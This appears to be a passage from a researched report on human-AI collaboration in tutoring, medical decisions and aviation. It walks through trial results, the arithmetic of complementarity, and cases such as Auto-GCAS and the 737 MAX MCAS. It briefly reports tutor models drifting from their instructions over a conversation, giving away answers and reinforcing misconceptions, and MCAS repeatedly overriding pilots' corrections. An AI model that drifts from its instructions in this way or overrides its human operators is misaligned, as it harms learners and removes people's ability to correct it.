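The hardest of the four is when to help. More help makes practice go better, but learners often learn something by working it out themselves. Too little help leaves a learner stuck, and she may then learn nothing. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who both worked on Cognitive Tutor, named this the assistance dilemma in 2007.

Suppose a student has 30 minutes to practise one skill. The figures for time and for learning per problem are invented.

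| Help | Minutes per problem | Problems done | Chance that one problem teaches the skill | Chance of mastering it in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 | 15% | 62% |
| Hints | 3 | 10 | 12% | 72% |
| Full answers | 1 | 30 | 1% | 26% |

Hints work best here, and full answers work worst, although they produce 30 correct solutions. But if each problem done with hints had only an 8% chance of teaching the skill, the last figure in that row would be 57%, and the student would do better with no help. A designer can measure the time per problem and the practice scores immediately, but has to test students without the help to find out how much each problem teaches.

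### Two chatbots in Turkish maths classes

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports the best-known test of this kind with a language model. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school took part in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised on set problems, then took an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

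The classes differed only in how they practiced. One group had textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but also had the correct solution to each problem, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the figures behind these adjusted scores.

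| | Textbooks and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam score | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

People often quote the 5.4-point difference between the first two exam scores as a 17% fall. GPT Tutor avoided almost all of that harm, but students who more than doubled their practice scores with it learned no more than students with a textbook.

Students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked it the same question, it was right only 51% of the time, so students may have done worse in the exam because they learned wrong methods or because they skipped the thinking. Bastani and colleagues favour the second explanation. Errors in GPT Base's logic lowered practice scores but made no clear difference to its effect on the matching exam problems. This is reasonable but not decisive evidence. For problems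 that GPT Base always solved correctly, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. GPT Tutor was given both the correct answers and instructions to withhold them, so the trial can't separate the effects of those two safeguards.

Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that even high achievers were too optimistic. These misjudgments weaken the case for letting learners decide how much help they get, since they may not notice when it harms their learning.

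### Why Harvard's result was different

Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) reported much better results in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*. In a Harvard physics course, 194 undergraduates studied one topic with an AI tutor and another in class, and the two halves of the group swapped after a week. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time, and felt more engaged.

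The class was a demanding comparison because students worked on problems together while experienced instructors gave feedback. According to the broadcaster KQED, Kestin gave the AI tutor the same activities and feedback notes he planned to use in class, and instructed it to have students try each problem before it revealed the answer.

In this respect Harvard's tutor resembled GPT Tutor, and the Harvard study did not test an unrestricted chatbot. That may explain why the Harvard students were not harmed, but not why they gained when the students with GPT Tutor did not. A more likely reason for the gain is that Harvard's AI taught new material in place of a class, so each student could set the pace. In Turkey, the AI helped only with practice, after a teacher had just covered the topic. According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), the Harvard researchers present the tutor as a first introduction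 to difficult material, which leaves class time for advanced problems and group work.

The students also differed. Harvard undergraduates are unusually good at studying alone, whereas the Turkish teenagers earned marks for their practice answers, which gave them a reason to ask the tutor for answers. The Turkish trial tested students on exam problems that closely matched the practice, while the Harvard trial tested their understanding of a new topic. Both trials tested students soon after the lesson, so neither measured what they remembered a month later.

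### What is left a week later

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, did test students later. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use any AI tool, and most of them used ChatGPT.

On an unaided test straight afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. After a week, the gap was 3.9 points, which could still be due to chance (p = 0.068). But the second test gives the fairer comparison, because nobody broke its rules. More of the students with AI had broken the rules of the first test, and excluding the rule-breakers reduces the first gain from 0.28 standard deviations to between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on who counts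 as one.

How students used the chatbot may explain why a general chatbot might help. In the chat logs, 61% of users had it explain things, 9% had it do the work, and 27% did both. The 9% who had it do the work handed in essays rated 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but had no advantage when writing alone a week later. That group was only about six of roughly 70 users, and they chose to work that way.

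Experiments that assign learners a way of working are more convincing. Contractor and Reyes found six in which researchers steered learners towards using the same AI tool as a tutor, for example with a prompt that withholds answers. Later test scores rose in four. Across 14 experiments of all kinds, they calculated an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on unaided tests (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), so the harm from GPT Base isn't typical.

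Everyone at Middlebury studied for about the same length of time, but students at home can use AI to finish early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined records from an adaptive maths program and found that students now took less time than before to complete problems that are easy to hand to a chatbot, but only when nobody was supervising them. They remembered less in later supervised tests. The evidence on memory comes mainly from extra questions that the program assigned at random, so the program's own choice of questions can't explain the decline. Access to AI was not random, though, and the students may have changed in other ways over the years. FutureEd, an education think tank, notes that the paper has not been peer-reviewed.

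Knowledge tracing also counts copied answers as correct, so the software may move a student on to material she isn't ready for.

Other trials also report gains. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), students revising for GCSE science, an exam that English pupils take at about 16, averaged 13.95 marks with an AI tutor and 11.39 with their usual revision. But 31% of the 929 students never took the final test (33.2% of the usual-revision group and 27.7% of the AI group). If those who left the usual-revision group were mostly its stronger students, the true gain is smaller. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that students learned more with tools that teachers had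 designed.

Most of these trials compare an AI tutor with something else, so they don't isolate the effect of adapting to the student. Contractor and Reyes report one that does, in which Chung and colleagues gave students in a high-school Python course either an AI tutor that adjusted the order and difficulty of problems to each student or the same tutor with a fixed sequence. gentic.news' *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations* seems to describe the same trial. If it does, 0.15 standard deviations is a fair estimate of what those students gained from letting software choose the next task.

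### Two ways to keep a tutor in the exchange

Software can also advise a human tutor, which makes it augmented cognition in the broad sense. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested a tool for people who tutor children in maths by online chat. Only the tutor sees the tool. When a child makes a mistake, the tutor can press a button, and a language model suggests three replies, such as a question asking the child to explain her reasoning. The tutor can send one, edit it, ask for others or ignore them all.

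The trial randomly gave the tool to about half of 783 tutors, who worked with 1,013 children in a southern US school district. After each lesson, children had to pass a short test, called an exit ticket, before starting the next one. They passed in 66% of sessions when the tutor had the tool and 62% when the tutor didn't. For tutors with the lowest ratings beforehand, the figures were 65% and 56%. That is a useful gain for about $20 per tutor per year.

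The improvement in pass rates may not have lasted, as there was no significant effect on the end-of-year maths test. The researchers had originally planned to use that test as their main measure, but switched to exit tickets because children kept moving between tutors with and without the tool, which made the two groups harder to compare. Wang and colleagues estimate that using the tool in a session raised the pass rate by 14 points. Having access to it raised the rate by only 4 points, which implies that tutors used it in fewer than a third of their sessions. Some tutors found its suggestions "too smart" for the child's age and had to simplify them.

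In the second arrangement, the AI drafts every message and a person approves it. Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a British maths platform, tried this with 165 students aged 13 to 15 and reported the results in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). A student who got the first question on a topic wrong received either a pre-written hint or a live chat. Some chats were with a human tutor alone. In the others, the LearnLM model drafted each message, and a tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw it.

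| | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, with a tutor approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of chat were far better than hints for correcting a mistake. The second row is a harder test because the student had no help with the new question. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 points there, but the 95% credible interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so the two may be equally good. The companies that made the model and the platform ran the trial, and it included no long-term test.

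Tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The trial reports only five factual errors, but that count seems to come from the tutors' review of only the 926 drafts they had changed, so it would leave out any errors in the drafts they approved unchanged.

The two designs give the tutor the same formal authority but different defaults. With Tutor CoPilot, the tutor writes her own reply by default, whereas with LearnLM the machine's reply is already there and writing a different one takes effort. I expect the second design to lead to more automation bias when a tutor is handling several chats, though neither trial measured it.

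### Learners who game the hints

Some learners take control in ways the designer didn't intend. In 2004 Ryan Baker and colleagues watched students use Cognitive Tutor and saw some click through the hints until the last one gave the answer, or try one number after another until the software accepted one. The researchers called this "gaming the system". Students who did it more had lower test scores afterwards, and no other off-task behaviour was nearly as strongly linked to poor learning.

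Chatbots make it easier for students to get answers without doing the reasoning. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of American science and engineering students in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. One response is to let the software decide when to help. Contractor and Reyes mention a 12-week chess programme in which one group got tips from an AI at key moments and another could also ask for advice at any time. Poulidis and colleagues, who ran the programme, report that the second group improved less.

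Withholding answers also has a drawback, because some students who ask for the answer really are stuck. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* identifies no earlier research on whether this kind of tutor changes its help as a student stays stuck. In the Eedi trial, the most common reason for changing a draft, at 44.3% of edits, was that LearnLM kept asking questions when the student had had enough. Tutors described students who had found the answer and wanted to move on when LearnLM tried to discuss how they had found it.

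The instructions can also lose their effect during a conversation. *SafeTutors* (2026) tested 10 openly available models as tutors and found that the rate of harmful teaching, which includes giving too much away and reinforcing misconceptions, rose from 17.7% to 77.8% as conversations went on. A designer who checks only the first reply would therefore miss most of the harmful teaching. The largest model tested has 72 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the strongest commercial tutors may do better.

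### Teachers who overrule, and thresholds that don't hold

The Cognitive Tutor software was meant to keep students on each section until they had mastered it, but teachers could move them. RAND, a US research organisation, randomly assigned 147 schools to use a course built around the software or to carry on as before. It reported in 2014 that students gained nothing in the first year, while high-school students gained about 0.2 standard deviations in the second. Adam Sales and John Pane later used data from the same evaluation to estimate the effect of a teacher moving a student to a different section. They found that it set the student back by about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly as much as high-school students had gained from the course in the second year.

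This may be weaker evidence for trusting the software than it seems, because teachers didn't choose these students at random. They may have moved the ones who were already doing badly for reasons the data didn't capture. Sales and Pane thought this unlikely to explain the whole effect, and they found that the effect may vary widely between classrooms. A teacher who moves the class on may have a good reason, such as an upcoming exam on later sections. The software could at least show her which students aren't ready and prompt her to explain why she is moving them, so that its designers find out when its estimates are wrong.

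Designers overrule everyone else in advance when they set the rule for moving on. In the Tutor CoPilot trial, a child who kept failing the exit ticket stayed on the same lesson and saw less new material, so a badly written ticket could hold her back for weeks.

Eedi's rule was lenient. A student moved on after one correct answer, or after getting all four of a unit's attempts wrong. Each question had four options. Suppose a student gets the first attempt wrong and then guesses, avoiding options she has already tried. She has one chance in three on her second attempt at that question, one in four on a new question, and one in three on her second attempt at that. Her chance of getting at least one right is

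1 − (2/3 × 3/4 × 2/3) = 67%

In the trial, about 95% of students who had a live chat "resolved" their misconception by this standard, compared with 87% of those who had a hint. Both figures are less impressive given that guessing alone would produce 67%. A student who moves on too early may catch up on a later topic, but schools should know that "completed" on a dashboard can mean the student made one lucky guess.

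### Systems that infer emotion

LearnLM's tutors changed its drafts partly because they could tell students were getting frustrated. Researchers have tried to give software the same ability with cameras and sensors. The OECD chapter lists heart rate, skin response, facial expression and pupil size among the signals they have used, although most products in schools still adapt only to what students know.

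In the European Union, much of this is now illegal in schools. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat. Tiredness and pain count as physical states, not emotions, so the definition doesn't cover a system that detects fatigue in a pilot or a lorry driver. In guidelines published that month, the European Commission interpreted the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. A system that looks for burnout or depression in staff or students would not qualify as medical, and safety means protecting life and health. Better learning is neither a medical nor a safety reason, so a school can't use a camera to detect bored students.

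Lawmakers gave two reasons for the ban. They doubted the science, because people express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations, and even one person may vary from day to day. That objection might weaken as the technology improves. They were also concerned about power, which better technology would not address. An adult can delete an app that watches her face, but a 14-year-old can't easily refuse a camera her school has installed.

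The ban leaves a tutor a good deal of room to recognise frustration early and stop asking questions before a student gives up, though critics can reply that it also rules out help she might want. According to the Commission's guidelines, the content of a typed message is not biometric data, although the rhythm of someone's typing is. A school's tutoring software may therefore respond when a student writes that she is fed up, or when she has made the same mistake four times. The tutors in the Eedi trial had little more information than this, since they never saw the students' faces.

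A system outside the ban may still face other duties. The Act classes software that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk, including when schools use the results to steer a student's learning, and will require human oversight of it. Knowledge tracing that determines when a student moves on would probably fall into this category, even if it uses no camera.

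## When does a person with AI do better than either alone?

A clinic that buys a diagnostic program may want to know whether its doctors decide better with the program than without it. It should also ask whether the doctors and the program together decide better than the program alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls it "human augmentation" when the pair outperforms the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" when the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Synergy is also called complementarity.

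Augmentation is much easier to achieve than complementarity. If a doctor is right 80% of the time and a program 85%, she gains five percentage points by copying all its answers, without contributing anything herself. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why, apart from legal and ethical reasons, anyone would involve a human then. Many trials can't show whether the human adds anything, because they never measure the AI alone. The Nairobi trials, for instance, compared clinicians with and without AI Consult, so they could show augmentation but not complementarity.

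### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose the doctor and the program each answer the same yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent.

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 68% | 12% |
| Doctor wrong | 17% | 3% |

When they agree, there is nothing to choose between. They disagree in 29% of cases, and one of them must then be right. If q is the share of disagreements that the doctor settles correctly, then

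accuracy of the pair = 68% + 29% × q

If she settles disagreements by tossing a coin, q is 50% and the pair scores 82.5%, which is the average of the two accuracies and worse than the program alone. To match the program's 85%, she has to settle 17/29 of the disagreements correctly, or about 59%, which she can do by always siding with the program. If she gets 75% right, the pair reaches about 90%, and if she gets them all right, it reaches 97%.

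A doctor who settles 55% of her disagreements with the program correctly therefore does better than chance, but her final decisions are still less accurate than the program's alone.

### Shared errors leave less to gain

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses the term "opportunity" for cases in which the person is right and the AI is wrong. Here they make up 12% of the total. The opportunity shrinks if the doctor and the program tend to get the same cases wrong. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the formula:

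both wrong = d × m + ρ√(d(1 − d) × m(1 − m))

where d is the doctor's error rate (0.20), m is the machine's (0.15), and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Each partner's accuracy stays the same in every row of this table.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Only the doctor right | Disagreements she must settle correctly to match the program | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
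| 0 | 3% | 12% | 59% | 97% |
| 0.4 | 9% | 6% | 64% | 91% |
| 0.7 | 13% | 2% | 78% | 87% |

At a correlation of about 0.84, the doctor is never right when the program is wrong, so no way of choosing between their answers can be more accurate than the program alone.

Guo and colleagues also derive a correlation above which no rule that uses only the partners' answers and confidence can beat the better partner. I would not design anything around this threshold yet. They calculate it as 0.8 when both partners are right 80% of the time, but the calculation uses an approximation meant for partners who do little better than chance. At 80% accuracy, the underlying formula gives 3.2, and a correlation can't exceed 1.

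People and machines make different mistakes in at least some tasks. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had people and image-recognition programs classify 4,800 pictures made harder by visual noise. The estimated correlation in the confidence behind their answers was about 0.4 between a person and a program, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two programs. When a statistical model combined the answers, a person and a program often did better than two people or two programs, though not when the program was too weak.

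Forecasting looks less promising. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that current models do not meet the conditions on error correlation by default across a range of real-world forecasting benchmarks. Prompting the models to make errors different from people's had limited effect.

Advice can itself create shared errors. Suppose the doctor sees the program's answers first and is still right 80% of the time overall. She is now right in 90% of the cases the program gets right and only 23% of those it gets wrong, instead of 80% of each. The share of all cases in which she is right and the program is wrong has fallen from 12% to 3.5%, so she has fewer opportunities to correct it. The breast-screening workflow that hides the AI's result from the radiologists avoids this.

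### What the experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They report differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23.

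| Pair compared with the better partner | Average difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decisions between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content, such as text | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person stronger alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain in creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between creative and decision tasks is statistically significant.

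Which partner was more accurate alone made the biggest difference. In one experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. If their errors were independent, the two disagreed about 48% of the reviews, and people settled roughly 60% of those disagreements correctly. To match the AI's accuracy, they needed to settle 69% of the disagreements correctly. In the same researchers' experiment with bird photographs, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help.

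Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation may be that people, who made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems, favour their own opinions. That means favouring the better partner when they outperform the AI and the worse one when they don't. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

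This is mainly evidence about augmented cognition, since the AI advised and the person decided. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to person and machine in advance, which is closer to collaborative autonomy. Their four results averaged +0.22, but with so few results, that could easily be chance. The meta-analysis did not record whether the AI adapted to its user, so it has little bearing on adaptive interaction.

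### Has generative AI changed the result?

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that these experiments predate frontier language models and mostly tested systems that sort things into categories. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis with generative AI only, and their October 2026 release covers 420 papers. The pairs again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better partner alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Excluding experiments with unusual results reduces the shortfall to 0.20. Although 0.35 is larger than the 2024 shortfall, it doesn't show that the problem has grown, because the two confidence intervals overlap and the studies differ in many ways.

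AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and had an agent built on a different company's model check other samples. That agent found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes it checked. It disagreed with 17% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, in cases where it couldn't get the full text. The researchers call for larger independent audits.

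A more serious limit is that only 54 of the experiments measured the AI alone, compared with 451 that measured people with and without it. Most researchers are still testing for augmentation. Since the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of the models in it are probably well below the level of the best available now.

Dividing the work was associated with better results relative to both people alone and the better partner (p = 0.031 for the latter). This gives some support to collaborative autonomy, but Vaccaro and colleagues made many such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. Results in medicine are worse than average. Moghaddam and Alipour cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which teams essentially never reached full complementarity.

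### Did people get a chance to learn?

A person has to know where the AI is weak to settle disagreements with it well. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most experiments gave people little chance to learn this. Participants typically had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never learned which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers.

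| Pair compared with the better partner | Average difference (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
| AI explains itself, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explains itself, feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

Explanations may do harm when people can't check them, perhaps because a plausible reason makes a wrong answer more convincing. With feedback, people can learn which explanations to trust. This fits the results, but no experiment in the set varied feedback alone, and the last row comes from only 24 results. Berger and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

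If they are right, the average in the meta-analysis understates how well people do with a system they have used for months. It may still be realistic for jobs with slow feedback. A radiologist may not learn for two years that a woman she cleared had cancer, and may never learn it if the woman goes to another hospital. A software tester who finds out within a minute whether a suggested fix works has a much better chance to learn.

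In these studies, the person did the learning. An adaptive system could also learn, for example, to withhold advice on the kinds of case where a particular doctor does better without it. A trial of such a system would directly test whether adaptive interaction can produce complementarity, but I have found none published.

### The conditions in the 2026 framework

In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) expect a person and an AI to do better together than either would alone when the two make different errors and everyone's role is clear. People also need to know what the AI does well and badly, trust it accordingly, and practise working with it before they depend on it.

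The framework divides a team's work into reasoning, memory and attention, and people and the AI share all three. For reasoning, people set the goals and judge competing values while the AI checks for inconsistencies. For memory, the AI retrieves past decisions and people check that they are accurate and still apply. For attention, the AI scans for anomalies and people investigate the ambiguous ones. A lender, for example, might use software to score every loan application while its staff decide the borderline cases and explain the decisions to applicants. The framework also calls for rules on disagreement, such as a confidence level below which the AI must defer to a person.

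Nobody has tested the framework as a whole. The paper contains no data, and Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence they draw on comes from laboratories, small deployments and early prototypes. Some of the conditions have separate support. The requirement that the person and the AI make different errors follows from the arithmetic, and the findings on divided work and feedback are consistent with the framework but don't establish cause. The claim about trust is weaker, because Gonzalez and colleagues cite the 2024 meta-analysis for the idea that pairs can do better than either member alone only when people rely on the AI appropriately, but that study did not measure how well people's trust matched the AI's reliability.

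Their advice on where to look for complementarity is also open to question. They put the "sweet spot" at classification, prediction and diagnosis under uncertainty, although Vaccaro and colleagues found losses in decisions between set options. Both could be right if the losses came from poorly designed advice, but someone has to show that better designs remove them. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) cites healthcare research that also casts doubt on that sweet spot. The research recommended using AI to screen low-risk patients and to give a second opinion on high-risk ones, but found that for patients in between, where uncertainty was greatest, not using AI at all was sometimes better.

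### When the machine fails

A good average can hide poor performance in the few cases where the machine fails. The National Academies discuss three ideas from human-factors research about what happens to the person in those cases.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more advanced the automation, the more crucial the person's remaining contribution, because the person has to deal with whatever the machine can't. But someone who rarely does the work by hand is less likely to have kept the skill, and taking over tends to bring a heavy workload. Bainbridge drew on industrial experience rather than an experiment, and later evidence on lost skills is mixed, as the studies of endoscopists showed. The argument applies most directly to collaborative autonomy, where the person is often the backup, but it also applies to a doctor whose advisory program goes down.

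The lumberjack effect is the idea that heavier automation helps people until it fails and then leaves them doing worse. The name refers to taller trees falling harder. The evidence comes from Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014), who pooled the 18 experiments that Jamieson and Skraaning later re-examined. Most of those experiments tested only students, so I would trust the effect more for simple laboratory tasks than for experienced professionals.

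Such an effect is easy to miss. Suppose people using a highly automated system get 95% of cases right when it works and 40% when it fails, while people using a simpler system get 90% and 70%. The highly automated system has the better average unless it fails in more than one case in seven. If it fails once in a hundred cases, an ordinary trial will clearly favour it, even though people handle its failures much worse.

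Mica Endsley's "automation conundrum" (2017) is that the more automation does and the more reliable it is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to notice critical information and be able to take over. Endsley based this on a review of experiments in which automation left people out of the loop. The test-track drivers who watched an almost faultless car hit an obstacle are an example. Automation also frees people for other tasks, which then compete for their attention. The National Academies point out that a clearer display helps only once the person looks at it.

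The conundrum is most serious for supervision and for cars that require the driver to keep watch. Adaptive interaction could ease it by occasionally handing some work back to the person, but it could also make it worse. For example, a pump that requires fewer and fewer confirmations from experienced nurses leaves the most capable staff least involved in its operation.

### What is left for the person as AI improves?

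Keep the doctor at 80%, with independent errors, and let the program get better.

| Program's accuracy | Only the doctor right, per 1,000 cases | Only the program right, per 1,000 cases | Disagreements she must settle correctly to match the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 120 | 170 | 59% |
| 90% | 80 | 180 | 69% |
| 95% | 40 | 190 | 83% |
| 99% | 8 | 198 | 96% |

In the last row, she disagrees with the program 206 times and is right 8 times. Unless she has some way to recognize those 8 cases, she will do better to follow the program every time.

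*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of people who treat the AI's advice as new evidence even when it overlaps with what they already know. A weak AI makes these people perform worse because they misuse advice that adds little. A very strong AI does better alone. The pair can outperform both the person and the AI only when the AI's strength is between these extremes, and this range narrows as the AI's knowledge overlaps more with the person's.

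The case for a human partner increasingly depends on what the person knows that the AI doesn't, such as whether a patient can afford a test. It may also depend on parts of the job that the AI still does badly, if people can identify them. In a 2023 experiment cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster on tasks the AI could do well. On a task just beyond its ability, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than those who didn't. AI can do much more now, but people still have to find out which tasks it does badly.

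Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Suppose a program makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, and two of them are disasters, each as harmful as 100 ordinary errors. Together, the 100 errors do as much harm as 298 ordinary ones. If adding a person raises the number of errors to 150 but prevents both disasters, the pair is less accurate than the program alone but does about half as much harm. Vaccaro et al. and Afroogh et al. both give this kind of reason for keeping people in high-stakes work.

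Keeping a person involved to catch disasters makes sense only if she does catch them, and the automation conundrum suggests that this gets harder as disasters become rarer. For complex, high-risk decisions, Afroogh and colleagues propose that the person should lead and the AI should criticise. The person then has to reach a view before the AI responds, which should keep her skills in use but loses some of the time that automation would have saved. They offer no trial showing how many serious errors this would prevent.

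## Who has the last word, and who answers for the result?

In all three models, the person and the machine will sometimes disagree, and one of them has to prevail. Aviation offers some of the best evidence about which one should, because some aircraft have systems that can move the controls against the pilot's wishes. One such system has saved pilots' lives, and another helped cause two crashes.

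### Two systems that can overrule a pilot

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. The pilot may have fainted in a tight turn or become disoriented. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes in which the pilot flew a working aircraft into the ground. Auto-GCAS predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a stored map of the terrain, and at the last moment rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. It then returns control to the pilot. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system has saved 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the figure at 12. Both organisations helped develop the system, and either count may be out of date.

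Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) report in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the designers ranked their aims. The system must first do no harm, then stay out of the pilot's way, and only then prevent a collision. To find out how late the system could wait, test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers then set it to act after an alert pilot would have pulled up, but while there was still room to recover. A disagreement at that point is therefore evidence that the pilot is wrong, because a pilot who hasn't yet pulled up is probably unable to.

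Pilots wanted to override Auto-GCAS at any moment, and early test versions let them. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes the engineer Mark Skoog in a safety catalogue as saying that a 0.3-second override could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. The designers therefore blocked the pilot's commands to roll or turn during a recovery. Pilots can still turn the system off with a switch on the control stick.

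Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to correct the feel of the control column. The plane has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted further forward, and they made the column feel too light when the nose was unusually high. MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor to measure the angle at which the main wings met the air.

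False readings from that sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, a pilot could move the stabiliser back with a switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again by a fixed amount, however far the stabiliser had already moved. If MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot reverses only 1.5, it is 3 degrees out of position after three rounds. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

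The pilots' repeated corrections were good evidence that MCAS was wrong, but the end of each correction triggered the software again.

| | Auto-GCAS | MCAS before the crashes | MCAS after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| What if a sensor is wrong? | The design favours doing nothing when in doubt | MCAS could act on one false reading | MCAS ignores the sensors if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
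| How much can it do? | One pull-up, just before impact | Repeated nose-down movements | One movement per event, within a limit |
| What do pilots know? | Arrows on their display close as a recovery approaches | The manual did not describe it | They train for its failures |
| How do they stop it? | With a switch on the stick | By recognising the fault and following an emergency procedure | The control column alone is enough to control the nose |

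A second sensor can show that a reading is wrong, but not which one. That is enough for MCAS, which can switch off because the aircraft can fly safely without it in normal conditions. A system that has to keep working would need a third sensor or some other way to tell which reading to trust.

Boeing already knew of a safer design from an earlier MCAS on a military refuelling aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that this version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser once per activation and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the stick. Pulling back is a sensible way to stop MCAS because the pilot is probably alert, but it would be a poor way to stop Auto-GCAS, whose pilot may be disoriented and instinctively make the wrong movement.

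### Should the person always win?

The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, comes close to saying that the person should always have the last word. Its *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* says that pilots must be able to override such systems instantly and must keep ultimate authority. Auto-GCAS meets part of that demand, since the pilot can switch it off, but it ignores some ordinary stick movements during a recovery. If the pilot's input always took priority, those movements would interfere with the recovery, and some disoriented pilots would die.

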